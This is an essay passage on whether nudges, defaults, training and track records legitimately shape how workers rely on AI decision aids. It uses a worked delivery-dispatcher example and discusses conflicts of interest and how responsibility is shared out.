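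A supplier that earns a fee each time a dispatcher accepts the aid's answer is in this position. On most routes, both do better if she follows the aid. On the 100 mountain deliveries in every 1,000, she is right on 80 and the aid on 60, so she should overrule it. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 44 of those 100. A default could make her follow the aid everywhere. An honest lesson could get her to follow it on ordinary routes just as well, but would also teach her to trust herself in the mountains. For every 1,000 deliveries, that would save the dispatcher 20 mistakes and lose the supplier 44 fees, so the supplier has no reason to offer the lesson, even if it is free to provide.

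An employer's interests are usually closer to the dispatcher's, since the firm loses money when she is wrong. They diverge when a manager's bonus depends on how many staff use the aid, or when the firm wants high usage figures to justify buying it.

A conflict of interest needn't involve selfishness, however. Hertwig and Ryall give the example of an elderly man whose symptoms mean colon cancer in 5% of cases and colitis, a milder disease, in the rest. A test identifies either disease correctly 90% of the time. He wants conventional treatment for cancer and natural remedies for colitis. His health service mostly wants the opposite, because drugs often work for colitis and cancer treatment barely prolongs life at his age. Left alone, he follows the test and makes the choice he would prefer 90% of the time. If he learned to take base rates into account, he would do so 95% of the time, because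 he would never choose conventional treatment, even after a positive test, when his chance of having cancer is about 32%. If the health service nudged him according to its own preferences, he would do so only 10% of the time. The model treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which a real patient would not, but it shows that a well-meant nudge can badly serve someone whose goals differ from the nudger's.

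The policymaker may also be mistaken about the facts. Hertwig and Ryall show that for every harmful nudge that comes from a conflict of interest, some false belief would lead a well-intentioned policymaker to choose the same nudge. For example, a manager who sincerely believes that the aid is 95% accurate in the mountains will set the same default as a supplier who collects a fee.

The result that the policymaker never boosts does not always hold. If nudges don't work in the situations where the two sides agree, the policymaker may boost if future conflicts are rare or unimportant enough, or if it cares little about the future. The model also has only one policymaker, and people in it never learn from experience. In reality, the employer, a trade union or a rival supplier could teach the dispatchers, who can also learn something from feedback. A firm should therefore not get all its training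 from the supplier that profits from acceptance.

Holding the policymaker to account helps only partly. In an extended version of the model, the policymaker serves three rounds and earns a bonus if the person's total result is not negative. It never boosts in the first round. Later, it boosts only if bad results have put a large enough bonus at risk and a boost could still secure it. If the person gets good results despite the nudges, the policymaker keeps nudging. A delivery firm could create a similar incentive by tying renewal of its contract to the accuracy of its dispatchers' final decisions, instead of how often they accept the aid's answers. It should then measure accuracy over enough deliveries that a lucky month can't secure the contract.

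### Would it still raise reliance if the aid were no better?

An employer could check an intervention by asking whether it would still raise reliance if the aid were no better than the user. If it wouldn't, it is a legitimate way to correct underreliance. People underrely on an aid only when following it more would make them more accurate, so an intervention that would raise reliance either way isn't correcting a mistake, even if it happens to help at the moment.

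The table applies the criterion to the dispatcher and the clinic's software, starting from an aid that is currently better than its user.

| Intervention | What would happen if the aid were no better | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Default that nobody monitors | The dispatcher would still follow the aid in 90% of disagreements | No |
| Default that the employer monitors | The employer would switch it off after about 10 deliveries per dispatcher | Yes, after a delay |
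| "Algorithms are standard here" | The message would be just as persuasive | No |
| Accuracy in the aid's best month | The aid would still look about five points better than the dispatcher | No |
| Full record of who was right in disagreements | The screen would show a tie | Yes |
| Base-rate training | The doctor would see that an alert doesn't raise a patient's risk | Yes, if she has current figures |

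The figure of 10 deliveries for the monitored default applies if the aid's accuracy has fallen from 85% to 70%, which is the dispatcher's own accuracy, and if fifty dispatchers pool the outcomes they learn.

Framing usually doesn't respect the user's judgment, because the choice of wording doesn't depend on how well the aid performs. "Right on 85 deliveries in 100" and "wrong on 15 in 100" both give the dispatcher useful information, but the positive version would increase reliance at any accuracy. Telling users that algorithms are standard could in principle respect their judgment, if their colleagues had each judged the aid for themselves and would have dropped a bad one. It doesn't if the colleagues use the aid because they got the same message.

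The "learning" label that Chacon and colleagues tested did better than most, because people's use of the labelled algorithm rose faster as its advice became more accurate. This doesn't quite meet the criterion, which is that the label should have no effect when the algorithm is no better than the user.

### Misleading track records

A selective track record can fail the criterion even when every number in it is true. Suppose a supplier tests an aid on 200 deliveries a month for a year and advertises its best month. If the aid is really 70% accurate, no better than the dispatcher, chance alone will make its monthly score vary by about three points either way, and its best month will be about 75% on average. An aid that is really 85% accurate would score about 89% in its best month.

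Leaving out a category of cases is just as misleading. The dispatcher's aid is right on 85% of all deliveries but on 88% of those outside the mountains. An advertisement that gave only its accuracy on "standard routes" would be correct but would leave out the mountains, the one place where she should overrule it. Another supplier might report that the aid corrected 255 of the dispatcher's mistakes per 1,000 deliveries, without mentioning that it was wrong on 105 deliveries where she was right.

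A record of every disagreement between the dispatcher and the aid is harder to manipulate. If the two were equally accurate, each would be right in about 210 disagreements per 1,000 deliveries, and the dispatcher could see that she had no general reason to defer to the aid.

The omission in the breast cancer infographic was probably innocent, which suggests that a firm should look for missing figures even when it trusts whoever made the display. It could ask the supplier to agree, before testing begins, on the period and types of delivery the record will cover, and to report errors in both directions.

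### Where the criterion goes wrong

The criterion is too strict about convenience. Moving the aid's advice onto the dispatcher's main screen, or speeding up a slow program, would raise reliance even if the aid were no better than she is. But neither change interferes with her judgment, because she can still weigh the advice as she likes. The criterion works better if it exempts changes that make the advice easier to get and applies only to pressure on her once she has seen it.

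It is also too strict about equally accurate aids. Suppose that the dispatcher and the aid are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, and that she has learned to recognise some of her own mistakes and some of the aid's, so that her RAIR and RSR are both 0.6. Her accuracy is then 0.49 + 0.21 × 0.6 + 0.21 × 0.6, or about 74%, which is better than either alone. She follows the aid in half of their disagreements. If she had previously ignored the aid completely, a lesson that brought her to this point would be a good one, even though it would raise her reliance on an aid that is no more accurate than she is.

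**The criterion is too lax when applied to averages.** An aid that is better than most dispatchers may be worse than the best of them. If a default makes everyone follow an 85% accurate aid in an additional half of their disagreements with it, a dispatcher who is right 90% of the time alone will lose 2.5 points of accuracy, even though the default may meet the criterion for the group. The same problem arises with mountain routes, so an employer should apply the criterion to each type of delivery and, where it has enough data, to each person.

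An intervention can make reliance track an aid's accuracy without respecting the user's judgment. For example, an employer could hide the override button from dispatchers, secretly monitor the aid, and restore the button whenever the aid got worse. The dispatchers' reliance would then track the aid's accuracy, but they would have no say in it. So an employer also needs to check that staff know about an intervention and can easily refuse it.

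The criterion is also ambiguous, because it can apply to a preselected box or to the employer's decision to preselect it. The box always fails, because it has the same effect on the dispatcher whatever the aid's accuracy. A careful employer's decision passes, because the employer would not have preselected the answer if tests had shown that the aid was no better than the staff. That decision also makes the default a useful recommendation. But this defence holds only for the aid that the employer tested, and it no longer applies if the aid changes without being retested.

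Because the criterion concerns what would happen with a worse aid, an employer can test it by giving some dispatchers one. The dispatchers would predict the outcomes of past deliveries, so the test would not delay any parcels. They would do this with and without the intervention, using either the real aid or a version with enough added errors to make it only as accurate as they are. The firm should tell them beforehand that some of them will get a weakened aid. If the intervention raises reliance equally with both versions, it is pushing people toward the aid regardless of its quality.

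### Responsibility and inequality

An intervention can pass all these checks and still put responsibility on the wrong people. Bovens worries that boosts distract from injustices that individuals can't fix, such as poor neighbourhoods without shops that sell healthy food. He draws on Nick Chater and George Loewenstein's argument that politicians and business leaders like policies aimed at individuals because these let them avoid changing the system. Chater and Loewenstein criticise both nudges and boosts on this ground. Hertwig and colleagues also criticise nudges for this, arguing that governments can use them to treat obesity or poverty as the result of bad personal decisions.

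Workplace training can easily shift blame onto the people trained. If a supplier's unannounced change to the model makes an aid less accurate, and a trained dispatcher keeps following it, her manager can point out that she took the course on checking the aid. But a dispatcher working alone sees too few outcomes to notice most declines quickly, and no course can make up for the outcomes she never sees. A supplier might also find it cheaper to offer customers a lesson on AI literacy than to publish a record of its updates.

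In their reply to Bovens, Hertwig and colleagues deny that boosting is a substitute for other measures. They describe it as one of several policies, alongside laws and taxes, and say boosting covers changes to people's surroundings as well as education. They add that new laws restricting companies come about because people fight for them. That is a fair answer to the claim that boosts must replace reform. But Bovens's worry is about what governments and firms will do, and the reply doesn't show that those with limited budgets will pay for both.

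The burden of training also falls unevenly. A dispatcher who works nights, has two jobs or left school early may get less from a course than her colleagues do. The machine-learning lessons helped only people who were already good at the task, which suggests that the same could happen with decision aids. Hertwig and Ryall similarly ask which groups would look for and pay for boosts that aren't free.

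Defaults tend to have the opposite effect. The next table uses the 85% accurate aid and a default that raises the share of disagreements in which people follow it from 40% to 90%.

| Accuracy alone | Accuracy without the default | Accuracy with the default |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 82.5% |
| 70% | 76% | 83.5% |
| 90% | 88% | 85.5% |

The gap between the weakest and strongest dispatchers shrinks from 18 points to 3, mostly because the weakest improve. Someone who cares mainly about equal results, or about the weakest dispatchers' customers, has a good argument for the default. But the 60% dispatcher has learned nothing, and if the aid fails, she will manage worst without it.

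The employer can reduce several of the demands that make boosts help some people more than others. It can hold the course during paid hours, repeat it for people who don't benefit the first time, and show counts instead of percentages so that dispatchers don't have to do the arithmetic. If large differences remain, the firm could offer the default to the dispatchers the course didn't help, provided it tells them why and lets them turn it off.

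Responsibility for mistakes could then depend on what each side can know. Only the firm can pool outcomes from fifty dispatchers or find out that the supplier has changed the model, so it should be responsible for errors caused by a decline in the aid's accuracy that it could have detected. The dispatcher should be responsible for ignoring a closed bridge that she knew about. But if she left the aid's answer in place because managers question every override, the firm is responsible for that mistake too.
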